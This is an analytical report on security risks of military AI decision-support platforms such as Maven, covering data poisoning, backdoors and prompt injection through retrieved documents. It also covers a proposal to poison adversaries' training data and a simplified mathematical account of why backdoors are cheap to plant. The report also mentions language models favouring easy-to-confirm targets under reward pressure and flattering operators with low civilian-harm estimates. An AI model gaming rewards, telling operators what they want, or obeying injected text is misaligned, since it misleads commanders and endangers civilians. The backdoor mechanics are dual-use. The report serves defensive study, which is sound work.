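# Security risks of AI decision-support platforms in military operations

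## How military decision-support platforms work and what data they use

A military decision-support platform is software that merges data from many sources and recommends targets or actions to people, who formally make the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces these systems back to the 1970s, when engineers built them as intricate decision trees and gradually added expert knowledge. Developers now use machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from large volumes of data, instead of writing the rules by hand. Nobody can check a pattern spread over millions of numbers in quite the way an engineer can read and check a hand-written rule, so far more depends on the data.

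A decision-support platform produces a list, a map or a paragraph of advice, but does not fire on anything. This distinguishes it from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The distinction is clear even though the exact meaning of "autonomous weapon" is disputed. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), no one can agree on what the term means.

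Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's main rule on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, nominates targets or ranks courses of action. They think such software has escaped scrutiny because officials presume that it leaves human judgment intact. They reject that presumption because the platform has already determined the options by the time a commander chooses among them.

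In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating each action. It also anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. The doctrine keeps commanders responsible in both cases.

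### The Maven Smart System

More is publicly known about the American Maven Smart System than about any other military decision-support platform. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017 as a program for labelling drone imagery, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Google took part at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and that Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it and has been the main industrial partner ever since.

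Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven day to day, wanted more than labelled video. Katrina Manson, a reporter who spoke with him every Friday for a year, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that much of his fight was to get around the intelligence bureaucracy and deliver AI directly to the people running operations. The resulting platform contains a lot of intelligence, but its users are operators. "Maven" is strictly the name of the whole program, which includes other work such as automatic target recognition. The software people log into is the Maven Smart System, though officials and journalists also call it "Maven".

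In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million to $1.3 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a long-term place in the budget, and moved its oversight to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Every combatant command now uses Maven, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* describes its expansion into logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgets.

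Counts of Maven users are uncertain. CSIS puts the number at more than 20,000 in May 2025, but its estimate of roughly 80,000 a year later relies on Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months. The Marine Corps has a firmer count of its own users, about 5,500 in one month of summer 2026. Since 1 October, all its commands, including reserves, can obtain accounts on any network they have authority to use. Terrill (2026) explained in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the earlier licence covered only certain commands, and only on the military's secret network.

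Maven displays a map with live feeds. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, connected its version to 179 distinct data sources in 2024, according to Manson's book, which CSIS cites. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, search satellite pictures and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. People review and validate these labels. A user can then select a boxed object and see which aircraft or launchers could strike it, ranked by an algorithm. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the system compares them on time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks an aircraft or launcher, orders the strike and watches the result in the same interface.

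Before Maven, this work ran through eight or nine separate systems, and people moved detections between them by hand, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley. An assessment of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that a cell of about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 could match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq invasion that drew on more than 2,000. Exercises are less demanding than war, but American forces have since used Maven in a war, where it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. Demonstrations of Maven leave out a drawback of removing the hand-overs between the old systems, which were slow but gave people a chance to notice that a detection looked odd.

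Language models, the general-purpose text programs behind chatbots, came to Maven later and run through a layer of Palantir software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and ask questions about them. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that draw on an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets users build functions on top of a language model without writing code. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends and how to respond. Officials put the volume of text at about 6 million pages a day.

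### Which language models Maven runs on

Palantir makes no AI models, as its technology chief Shyam Sankar said in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), so its platforms use other companies' language models. Until 2026 the supplier was Anthropic, whose Claude was the first leading commercial model on the Pentagon's classified networks. In a contract dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on keeping its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and set a six-month deadline for removing its products. A court in San Francisco ruled against the exclusion in August, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026).

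A source told Reuters in March that Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Anthropic's tools and would have to rebuild parts of the software to remove Claude as ordered. CNA published the Reuters report as *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*.

Accounts differ on when Maven's move off Anthropic's Claude was complete. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* (MyJoyOnline) reports that several people told the BBC the Pentagon was still using Claude at the end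 of that month, including in operations against Iran, and that multiple sources described it as embedded in Maven. The article also includes the official statement of 5 October that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The exact date remains uncertain because Michael had an interest in describing a smooth transition and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous.

On 11 October, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude and now uses models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, together with open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the users who build an application choose its model. Maven's language model can therefore differ from one application to the next, so there is no single model whose weaknesses an attacker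 could study or a defender could test.

### Comparable systems

NATO adopted Maven in March 2025, and some American allies use it to share intelligence with Washington. Other armed forces have their own systems, but much less public information is available about them. In Gaza, the Israeli military has used two programs described by journalists: Lavender, which proposes people as targets, and the Gospel, which proposes buildings. Ukraine has used commercial suppliers. Wood and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that says it has collected 2 billion images from Russian social media and has offered its services to Kyiv; they consider its reliability unclear. American doctrine writers treat Chinese and Russian progress in AI as a reason to hurry, but neither government has published nearly as much about its systems as the Pentagon and Palantir have about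 Maven.

### One target, six steps

A scenario from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, with a few details added here, helps trace the data. Enemy missile launchers are hidden in a wood near a village. The platform's upstream data are everything it depends on before it produces an output, from training pictures to commercial satellite images and typed reports. Its attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could affect the system, and the upstream data make up much of it. The provenance of a piece of data is a record of where it came from and what people or programs have done to it since.

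1. Collection. A drone films the wood, a satellite photographs it, an antenna picks up two commanders talking, and a villager posts a picture of vehicles on the road. The military owns some of these sensors. Companies own others, among them the satellite firm Maxar, whose technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its imagery. A related Palantir product, MetaConstellation, also takes in radar, acoustic detectors and the position reports that ships broadcast about themselves. The enemy needs no computer access to interfere at this step, because the enemy controls the scene and can cover a launcher or build a wooden one. A crew can broadcast a false position, anybody can post a picture, and an employee of a commercial supplier, or an intruder in its network, can change a file before the military receives it.

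2. Labelling and training. This happens long before the launchers reach the wood. People mark launchers, trucks and tractors in a great many pictures, and a computer-vision model learns from the marked examples what to put a box around. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has handled the production of such models for Maven. Language models learn first from web text, books and code that their makers gather. The Pentagon then customises commercial models with its own data, and since June 2026 American agencies have been able to train Nemotron models on isolated networks and keep the results, as Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reported. Isolation protects that last round of training. It does nothing about the public text that went into the model earlier. So the people who could alter this step range from a labeller or an insider with access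 to the training files, through the staff of a model company, to a stranger who publishes a web page that the company later collects.

3. Database records. The platform also needs to know what is already on file about the place: maps, earlier target entries, the positions of friendly forces, where civilians live. Intelligence agencies, military units and allies supply these records, and some now enter through Maven directly, since the Marine Corps has replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application. Anyone with permission to write to a database can alter it, and so can an intruder who has taken over such a person's account. A record can also go wrong with nobody touching it, because the village has grown and the map has not changed.

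4. Data fusion. The platform combines the reports into one estimate of what is in the wood. Palantir supplies the software that does this, and other companies' systems feed their own detections into it. Anyone able to change that code or the rules for matching reports could change the estimate, though an attacker who has already corrupted one of the sources hardly needs to.

5. Recommendation. The launchers now appear on a ranked list, with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of harm to civilians nearby. An analyst asks for strike options and the platform pairs weapons with aircraft. When news comes that the launchers are about to move, the analyst asks again, this time only for aircraft already overhead, and the revised option has a larger blast radius. Palantir, the model companies and the users who build applications all supply parts of this step. They could alter it, and so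 could the writer of any document that the language model reads along the way.

6. Approval. A person orders the strike or refuses. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's scenario an analyst, the authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the revised option together. They may be looking at very little of what lies underneath it: a person who saw Palantir demonstrate Maven told the BBC that officials often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. Whoever prepares the brief can change the decision, as can someone who has taken over an account with the authority to order a strike. Nobody need do either if the approver is inclined to agree anyway. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

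Commanders tend to trust a fused estimate more when several sources support it, and the revised doctrine gives AI the job of comparing data from multiple platforms "to corroborate veracity of collected information". Suppose one wood in a hundred hides launchers, and a certain kind of report is ten times as likely when launchers are present as when they are absent. One such report raises the probability of launchers from 1% to about 9%, and two independent reports raise it to about 50%. If the second report only repeats the first, as when a news item is based on the villager's post, the probability stays at about 9%, but software that treats the two as independent will show about 50%. Provenance therefore matters at this step, and working out which of the 179 feeds share an origin is a large task.

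### Secrecy, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually try to protect three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means that nobody has wrongly altered the data or the software. Availability means that users can reach the system when they need it. An enemy who copies the target list violates confidentiality, one who edits it violates integrity, and one who jams the network takes away availability.

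The wooden launcher violates none of them, because the drone films it accurately, the encrypted link delivers the video unchanged, and the database stores the file intact. The conclusion that the launcher is real is still false. Integrity in this sense covers only how data is handled, not whether it was true to begin with.

### Four causes of a wrong output

If Maven draws a yellow box marked "launcher" around a farm truck, the cause could be poisoned training data. Data poisoning, which enters at step 2, is the deliberate corruption of a model's training data so that the model learns something false or harmful. An attacker may aim to cause errors in general or to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. A model with a backdoor might identify every truck correctly except those with a certain mark on the roof. Backdoors are hard to find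 because testers seldom happen on the trigger. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that such behaviour can survive testing by a red team, a group that attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses, but they note that this evidence comes from experimental settings.

Deceptive live input is data that the enemy has arranged to mislead a model that may itself be sound. A decoy is a simple example. In an evasion attack, the enemy alters or stages an input so that a trained model misreads it, perhaps with a pattern of paint that means nothing to a human observer. Text can also be deceptive. Platforms often rely on retrieval, which is looking up documents when a question is asked and giving them to a language model to answer from. One of those documents may contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. A false entry that an intruder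 has typed into a target database is also deceptive live input, since the platform reads it while working on the case. Deceptive input can therefore arrive at step 1, at step 3 or through the documents at step 5.

A platform can make mistakes without enemy interference. Its records may be out of date or wrong. Perhaps the farmyard was a launch site eight years ago and nobody updated the entry, or a tired analyst swapped two digits of a coordinate. The model can also misidentify objects, since trucks and launchers look alike from above in poor light, and a model trained mostly on desert images may do badly on images of woodland. Language models add less familiar faults, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several that could arise in a military platform. If developers reward a model for confirmed targets, it may come to favour targets that are easy to confirm over those that matter. A model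 may also give operators the answers they want, such as an estimate of civilian harm that is too low.

These causes can overlap. An enemy who discovers that a model confuses trucks with launchers in poor light can exploit the error by parking trucks where the model will mistake them for launchers. The yellow box looks the same whatever the cause, but the remedies differ. Retraining the model on clean data won't fix an outdated map, for example, and a backdoor will remain after the map is corrected. To tell the causes apart, an investigator has to trace back through the steps to find out what data the model was trained on, what input it received that day, and who wrote that input.

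## Three views of the security risk

People who study platforms such as Maven mostly agree on what can go wrong, but they disagree about how much of the danger comes from an enemy tampering with data, from stale records and overworked staff, and from fielding the technology too late. The three camps seldom respond to one another directly, and a person can partly agree with more than one.

### Data as a main target of war

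In *The Data Is the Target*, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026) observe that decision-support platforms are spreading because armed forces believe they work. Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own systems, and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find American bases. Anything that gives one side an advantage is worth attacking, so Bresnick and Probasco expect an enemy to attack networks, data centres and undersea cables as well as ships and tanks, and to target the data that the platforms learn from and read.

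Bresnick and Probasco's central point is that there is a trade-off between performance and security. A platform generally does better with more data, so armed forces have a reason to combine their own sensor readings and intelligence with commercial and public material. But this also makes the platform more vulnerable, because armed forces do not control the outside sources. As an example of the risk, Bresnick and Probasco cite an incident in which American forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system misled analysts about its cargo. AI also makes it easy to forge images, documents and whole news stories.

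The chance that a platform contains corrupt data rises quickly with the number of feeds. Central Command's Maven had 179 feeds in 2024. If each had a 1% chance of being corrupt in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was corrupt would be 1 − 0.99^179, or about 83%. With 20 feeds it would be about 18%. But a corrupt feed does not necessarily lead to a wrong recommendation, because other feeds may contradict it, and adding feeds makes a contradiction more likely too. Which effect is larger depends on how the software weighs conflicting reports.

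INSS, Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, adds that a poisoner may not need to break into a protected system, as hackers usually do, or reach an audience, as propagandists must. Developers routinely collect public web pages, reuse open datasets and download other people's models, so an attacker can succeed just by leaving corrupted material where a future system is likely to pick it up. Human analysts may not catch the problem, because they also read Wikipedia and the scientific literature and may rely on the same corrupted information as the machine. INSS also warns that an enemy could plant a backdoor well before a crisis and leave it dormant until then.

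INSS concludes that poisoning is no longer hypothetical and that those in charge of military systems should assume some of it will happen. But its four cases are all civilian: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose behaviour users quickly changed in 2016; manipulation of Wikipedia and of LAION, a public collection of images; the Russian-linked Pravda Network, which placed manipulated content in Wikipedia's language editions; and corrupted medical data that misled a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. These cases are good evidence that poisoning works on systems that draw on open data, but it is an inference that it would also work on a targeting platform on a classified network.

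Others in this camp acknowledge the gap. Analysts in Israel, writing in Breaking Defense (2026), complain that the Pentagon pays for tools to detect fake images, video and audio but neglects the corruption of the models that analysts use to tell real from fake. They concede that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered this problem in its own systems. The evidence Rosen and Anderson-Samways rely on is also experimental. The worst failure they describe is a backdoor that makes a model pick out allied forces instead of enemy forces.

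Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry most about the commercial models inside the platforms, which may not have been tested enough for this use. They want Congress and the Pentagon to fund more testing now, before a Pentagon team set up under the 2026 defence budget law finishes its standard method for assessing models. They also propose automated tools to find and repair tampering, a trial of a specially secured data centre for running and adapting models, and purchasing rules that require resistance to manipulation.

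### Ordinary faults as the cause of known harm

Another group of writers studies mistaken killings in American strikes and finds causes that don't involve sabotage. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) begins with two strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in October 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The other, in August 2021, killed 10 civilians, including seven children, after American forces misidentified them. Both strikes happened before Maven had spread to thousands of users.

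Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, attributes the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to outdated information and missed changes in satellite pictures, citing former military officials and unnamed people familiar with the campaign. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, also blames human decisions, made over many years, and says language models had nothing to do with the targeting.

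Haste and weak access control are also security risks. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that people could come to rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review. Albergotti's more immediate worry is that reviewers can't keep up with a platform that compiles targets faster than before. A 2025 Army memo criticised an early version of NGC2, the Army's new command network, for poor control over who could see what.

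Dominika Kunertova (2026) takes a more general version of this view in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*. She led the study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, with the NATO Office of the Chief Scientist, drawing on interviews, a closed expert workshop and a set of future scenarios. She concludes that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability and that people remain the most vulnerable element, because they fall for phishing, have biases, and lose skills once they delegate tasks to machines. In one of her scenarios, armed forces keep the risks manageable with disciplined cybersecurity and a resilient power supply. However, she includes the poisoning of training data among an adversary's options, and she expects the consequences of interference to grow as commanders come to depend on AI.

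The practical case for addressing ordinary faults first is good. Up-to-date maps, tightly restricted accounts and enough time for reviewers save lives whether or not an enemy is tampering with anything, and several of these measures would also hinder a saboteur.

Nobody has publicly shown poisoning at work in a military operation. Whether that justifies giving it little attention depends on how likely investigators would be to recognise poisoning and make it public. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance that an enemy had poisoned a platform in some war. If investigators would uncover and publish nine such cases in ten, the lack of published cases should lower that estimate to about 2%. If they would uncover and publish only one in ten, it should fall only to about 18%. The lower detection rate seems nearer the truth, given secrecy and because, as Kunertova stresses,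 foreign interference is hard to tell from a system failure. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which runs a programme called SABER to test the security of military AI, has said only that the operational risk is largely unknown.

The usual remedy for stale records, checking them against more and newer information, also has a drawback. Albergotti notes that an internet search could have shown that the target in Minab was a school. A platform that searched the internet before every strike would make fewer errors of that sort, but it would also read pages that anyone can write, including an enemy who wants to protect a barracks by listing it as a clinic.

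### Delay as the greater danger

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the opposite priority in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum of 9 January 2026. He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means, roughly, how well an AI system does what its operators intend.

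Hegseth attached deadlines and powers to the argument. The Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange with suppliers for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and the ability to meet that deadline becomes a main criterion for buying models. His list of "blockers" to remove includes obstacles to data sharing, certification and testing, and the authorisations to operate that software needs before it may run on military networks. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Agent Network, one of the seven projects meant to set the pace, will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

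Hegseth also wants the military to share far more data. Military departments had 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data, and anyone who refuses a data request from the AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), Hegseth's AI strategy was the Pentagon's third in four years, and officials had been trying for about as long to make data centrally available. When Hegseth presented the strategy at SpaceX in Texas, he called data hoarding a national security risk and said that barriers to data sharing, authorisation and testing would now count as operational risks (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

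None of this amounts to indifference to security. Hegseth promised in the same speech that the department would employ AI "securely", and the strategy includes standards for secure data centres. But the unclassified memorandum never mentions data poisoning, and "imperfect alignment" is a different problem from an enemy's sabotage. Anyone who reads the document as a considered judgment that poisoning is a price worth paying is reading in something that Hegseth did not write. (He also issued a classified annex, which may deal with such threats.)

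The reasoning can still be extended to security, and it is persuasive. A military force that waits for a safer platform keeps using slower methods that have their own errors. Suppose a two-month test would lower the chance of a disastrous attack on a platform from 5% to 3%. The delay is worth it only if the harm from the disaster would exceed 100 months of the platform's benefit. If the test lowered the chance to 1%, the threshold would fall to 50 months. The case for speed is therefore stronger when tests reduce the risk less, and people who want more testing have to show that the tests find problems.

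Hegseth expects AI tools to improve through use. He wants operators to try them in the field, report back within days, and receive updates faster than the enemy can adapt. Software companies work this way, and it suits faults that people notice, such as a model that mistakes tractors for launchers. It does much less against a backdoor, because operators have nothing to report until the trigger appears, and the enemy may well choose when that happens.

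Replacing models frequently has mixed effects on security. It can remove a model that an enemy has spent years learning to fool. But it also brings in a new model every few months, trained on data the Pentagon did not choose, and the government has at most 30 days to examine each one between public release and deployment. The order to open up data also has mixed effects. An analyst who can see another service's records may notice that a target entry is out of date, but an intruder in that analyst's account can also see, and perhaps alter, more records.

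### Poisoning an enemy's data

If corrupted data can cripple a targeting system, armed forces may want to use it as a weapon as well as defend against it. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that American intelligence agencies, with military support, corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI in peacetime. An enemy drone might then misidentify American vehicles in wartime. His article, *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), appeared in *Articles of War*, which is published by the Lieber Institute at West Point. He thinks human agents with access to a foreign laboratory or contractor would be more effective than hackers, though harder to place.

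Poisoning is attractive partly because, Conti estimates, it is cheap to carry out and the damage is expensive to find and repair. The enemy might lose confidence in its AI and return to slower human methods, or keep using a system that performs worse. He cautions that corrupted training data might make misidentification more likely, especially in combination with camouflage and decoys, but would not guarantee it.

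#### The legal case

Conti would run the operations as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires the president to approve each operation in a formal finding and to notify Congress. He would also use three principles from the law of war as guidance, even where they are not strictly binding in peacetime. Distinction would limit the targets to military systems. Proportionality would rule out excessive harm to civilians, so planners should design any hidden trigger to work only in clearly defined military situations. Necessity would require a concrete military advantage.

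American law cannot settle whether poisoning another state's dataset is lawful internationally. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American legal scholars, examined that question in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, using China's AI research as their test case, though they say they do not advocate such operations. They start with the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence, with the affected state's consent or with the Security Council's authority. China's development of AI is very unlikely to count as an armed attack, so the United States could not plead self-defence. They think it would hardly need to, because poisoning a dataset is unlikely to amount to force.

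A second rule, against intervention in another state's affairs, is harder to satisfy. An operation breaks it when it is coercive and concerns matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think that whether an operation breaks the rule depends on what the attacker means to achieve. If the United States corrupted data to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected right, that could be coercion. A narrower operation might break no rule, since international law has no general ban on sabotage by computer, just as it has none on espionage. There is little state practice to use as a guide.

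Samuel White, of the National University of Singapore, reaches a less reassuring conclusion from much the same law in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026). The law of war applies once an armed conflict exists, and poisoning mostly happens before one begins. If a poisoned model causes deaths three years later, the law still does not apply to the original act. Most of the rules therefore do not cover Conti's proposal, largely because of its timing. White would fill the gap with the Martens Clause, an old provision under which humanitarian principles still apply in cases that treaties do not cover. He admits that lawyers disagree about what the clause means and that, on the orthodox reading, it has no force before a conflict begins.

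In wartime, the law protects civilian objects from attack, but lawyers dispute whether data is an "object". If it is not, the core targeting rules may not protect civilian datasets, as Articles of War's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* explains.

#### Misdirected strikes

A targeting system that has learned something false may keep firing, but at someone else. In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, describes a hypothetical occupation in which the occupier's opponent gives villagers toy turtles. The shells carry a pattern that the software in the occupier's automatic sentry guns mistakes for a rifle, so the guns shoot villagers who are carrying the toys. Kwik considers handing out the turtles an unlawful attack on civilians in itself, because the opponent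 intended the guns to fire on them.

Most cases are less clear, because the side that interferes seldom has full control of the enemy's system, and each side can plausibly blame the other. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Kwik proposes sorting countermeasures by what their user knew and intended about the harm. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force legal officer, looks at control instead. In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026), he suggests that a state that takes over an enemy missile in flight and uses it to cause harm probably becomes the attacker, whereas one that only deflects the missile probably does not. He expects many cases in between to be hard to classify.

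Decision-support platforms are a harder case still, because a person decides whether to act on the corrupted advice before a strike. Kwik asks whether it was reasonable for the operator to follow the advice, and whether the poisoner could have foreseen that the operator would. The harm to civilians is the same whatever the answers are. Conti accepts that an enemy might blame the United States for such deaths, and he expects some enemies to keep using a damaged system as long as it still destroys things. Those enemies are the least likely to check a doubtful target, so his proposal endangers civilians most in a case he himself foresees.

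#### Spread into civilian data

White compares poisoned data with poisoned petrol. Contaminated fuel disables an armoured vehicle and little else. But military and civilian users share, copy, combine and reuse datasets, so the corruption may end up in a hospital's software or a relief agency's logistics. Once a model has learned from bad data, removing the effect can be difficult or impossible. Conti's precisely designed triggers, if they work as intended, would limit what a poisoned model does but not who trains on the data.

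The risk depends on how the data is poisoned. Data that an agent corrupts inside a closed military laboratory may well stay there, but corrupted material on the open web can reach anyone, including the poisoner's own side. American developers also collect data from the open web.

#### Escalation

Bresnick and Probasco warn that an intelligence service that intends only to fool a targeting system could set off economic losses, civilian deaths or a wider conflict. Civilian deaths are probably the most likely trigger for a wider conflict. In Kunertova's analysis, governments respond to the effects of an attack and not to whether the system involved used AI, so a poisoned platform that strikes the wrong country's ship would cause much the same crisis as any other mistaken strike. Poisoning also confuses the question of who is responsible, because the government whose platform fired may mistake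 a fault for sabotage, or apologise for a fault when the cause was sabotage.

The other route is retaliation, which Conti expects. He says the United States is particularly vulnerable because its military systems rely on open, commercial and foreign data. This concession seems to damage his proposal more than he allows. A state that depends heavily on data it doesn't control has a strong interest in other states leaving such data alone, and it will find that hard to ask for while secretly interfering with such data itself.

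### The questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement is about four questions of fact. An attempt at corruption leads to a wrong strike only if the enemy succeeds at all four stages, so the overall chance is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes success at the earlier stages. If each probability were 50%, the attempt would succeed about 6% of the time. If people caught 90% of wrong outputs instead of 50%, that figure would drop to about 1%. This favours defenders, who can lower the overall chance by improving their defences at any stage. But the enemy can try again, and 20 independent attempts, each with about a 6% chance, would give about a 72% chance of at least one success.

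1. Can an enemy reach the data? Anyone can publish a web page or build a wooden launcher, whereas changing a classified target record takes an insider or an intruder. Bresnick and Probasco's argument is strongest for sources that armed forces do not own. If most successful routes turn out to run through stolen passwords and careless permissions, the remedy is the ordinary kind of security that writers on everyday faults already recommend.

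2. Would the corruption change an output? One false report among 179 feeds may carry no weight, or it may decide the matter if the other feeds have nothing on that particular wood. A model may also lose a planted behaviour when the Pentagon trains it further. Poisoning could be easy to carry out and still achieve little, which would weaken both the warnings about it and the proposal to use it.

3. Would controls detect it? INSS reports that screening tools struggle with poisoned samples designed to look valid, and that auditing a whole model is expensive and can miss small distortions. Hegseth's plan to improve systems in use depends on a favourable answer here, since nobody can send an update for a fault that nobody has found.

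4. Would people catch it? The mistaken strikes that Crootof and Albergotti describe are evidence that human review can fail with no enemy trying to deceive the reviewers. Writers cite such failures as a reason to worry about ordinary faults before sabotage. They are also a reason to worry about sabotage, because a reviewer who overlooks an old error in a target record is unlikely to notice a new one that an enemy has put there on purpose.

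## Can an enemy corrupt the data that models learn from?

To poison a decision-support platform, an enemy has to get bad examples into a training set, and those examples have to change what the model does. Researchers have measured the effect of bad examples fairly well, because anyone with enough computers can poison their own model. Getting the examples into a training set is harder to study from outside. How hard it is for the enemy also varies a great deal, since a military platform's models may learn from web pages, satellite pictures, contractors' labels and classified files.

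### How training turns examples into behaviour

A model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. An imaginary classifier, for example, might receive an overhead picture of a vehicle and answer "launcher" or "truck". Its parameters start out random, so its answers are random too. A training program feeds it a picture that a person has labelled, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss. The program makes those changes and repeats the process with the next picture. After enough rounds, the classifier gets most pictures right, including new ones. Language models learn in the same way, except that nobody has to label anything. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an existing text, and the program compares the prediction with the actual token.

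The program never checks whether a label is true. If someone labels a launcher "truck", that example shifts the parameters just as a correct one would, but in the wrong direction. Thousands of correctly labelled launchers usually pull the parameters back, so one bad label has almost no effect.

Backdoors depend on bad examples that contain something found nowhere else in the training set, because clean examples then don't contradict the false rule. Suppose the only vehicles in the training set with a white cross on the roof are launchers labelled "truck". No clean picture contradicts the rule that a cross means a truck, and adding another million clean pictures without crosses would not change that.

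### The attacker's problem

Write D for the clean training set and P for the poisoned examples. Training on both together produces a model f_P:

f_P = the model that minimises the sum of loss(f(x), y) over all examples (x, y) in D ∪ P

Here x is a picture and y its label. The attacker has in mind a set of inputs T, such as launchers with a cross, and a wrong answer t, such as "truck". The problem is then to choose P so as to

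maximise Pr[f_P(x) = t] for x drawn from T, subject to |P| ≤ k and accuracy(f_P) ≥ accuracy(f_∅) − ε

where f_∅ is the model that the clean data alone would have produced. The number k is how many examples the attacker can place, and ε is the largest drop in ordinary test accuracy that the defenders would overlook. An exact solution is out of reach in practice, because trying out each candidate P means training a whole new model. Attackers settle for examples that work on many models.

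The accuracy condition is easy to meet. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solved a simplified version of the problem exactly, using a single artificial neuron that sorts random points into two classes. Their attacker adds a trigger of strength α (in a picture, roughly how visible the mark is) to a fraction π of one class and gives those points the other class's label. When π is small, the attack's success rises in proportion to π, while accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π². An attacker who poisons a tenth as many points therefore keeps about a tenth of the gain, while the change in accuracy that could reveal the attack shrinks to about a hundredth.

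Seddik and Seddik also calculated how strong the trigger must be. In a model that can only reweigh fixed features, success depends on πα², where π is the amount of poison and α is the trigger's strength, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. Modern networks learn their own features, which lets the poison create a detector for the trigger itself. Success then depends on πα⁴, and the same attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. Networks trained on small standard datasets of digits, clothing and everyday objects showed the same advantage for the attacker. The calculation covers a single neuron, which is far simpler than Maven's vision models, so these exponents can't be used to estimate a real attack. The results do suggest that security audits based on fixed-feature models will be too optimistic.

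### What poisoning could do to a vehicle classifier

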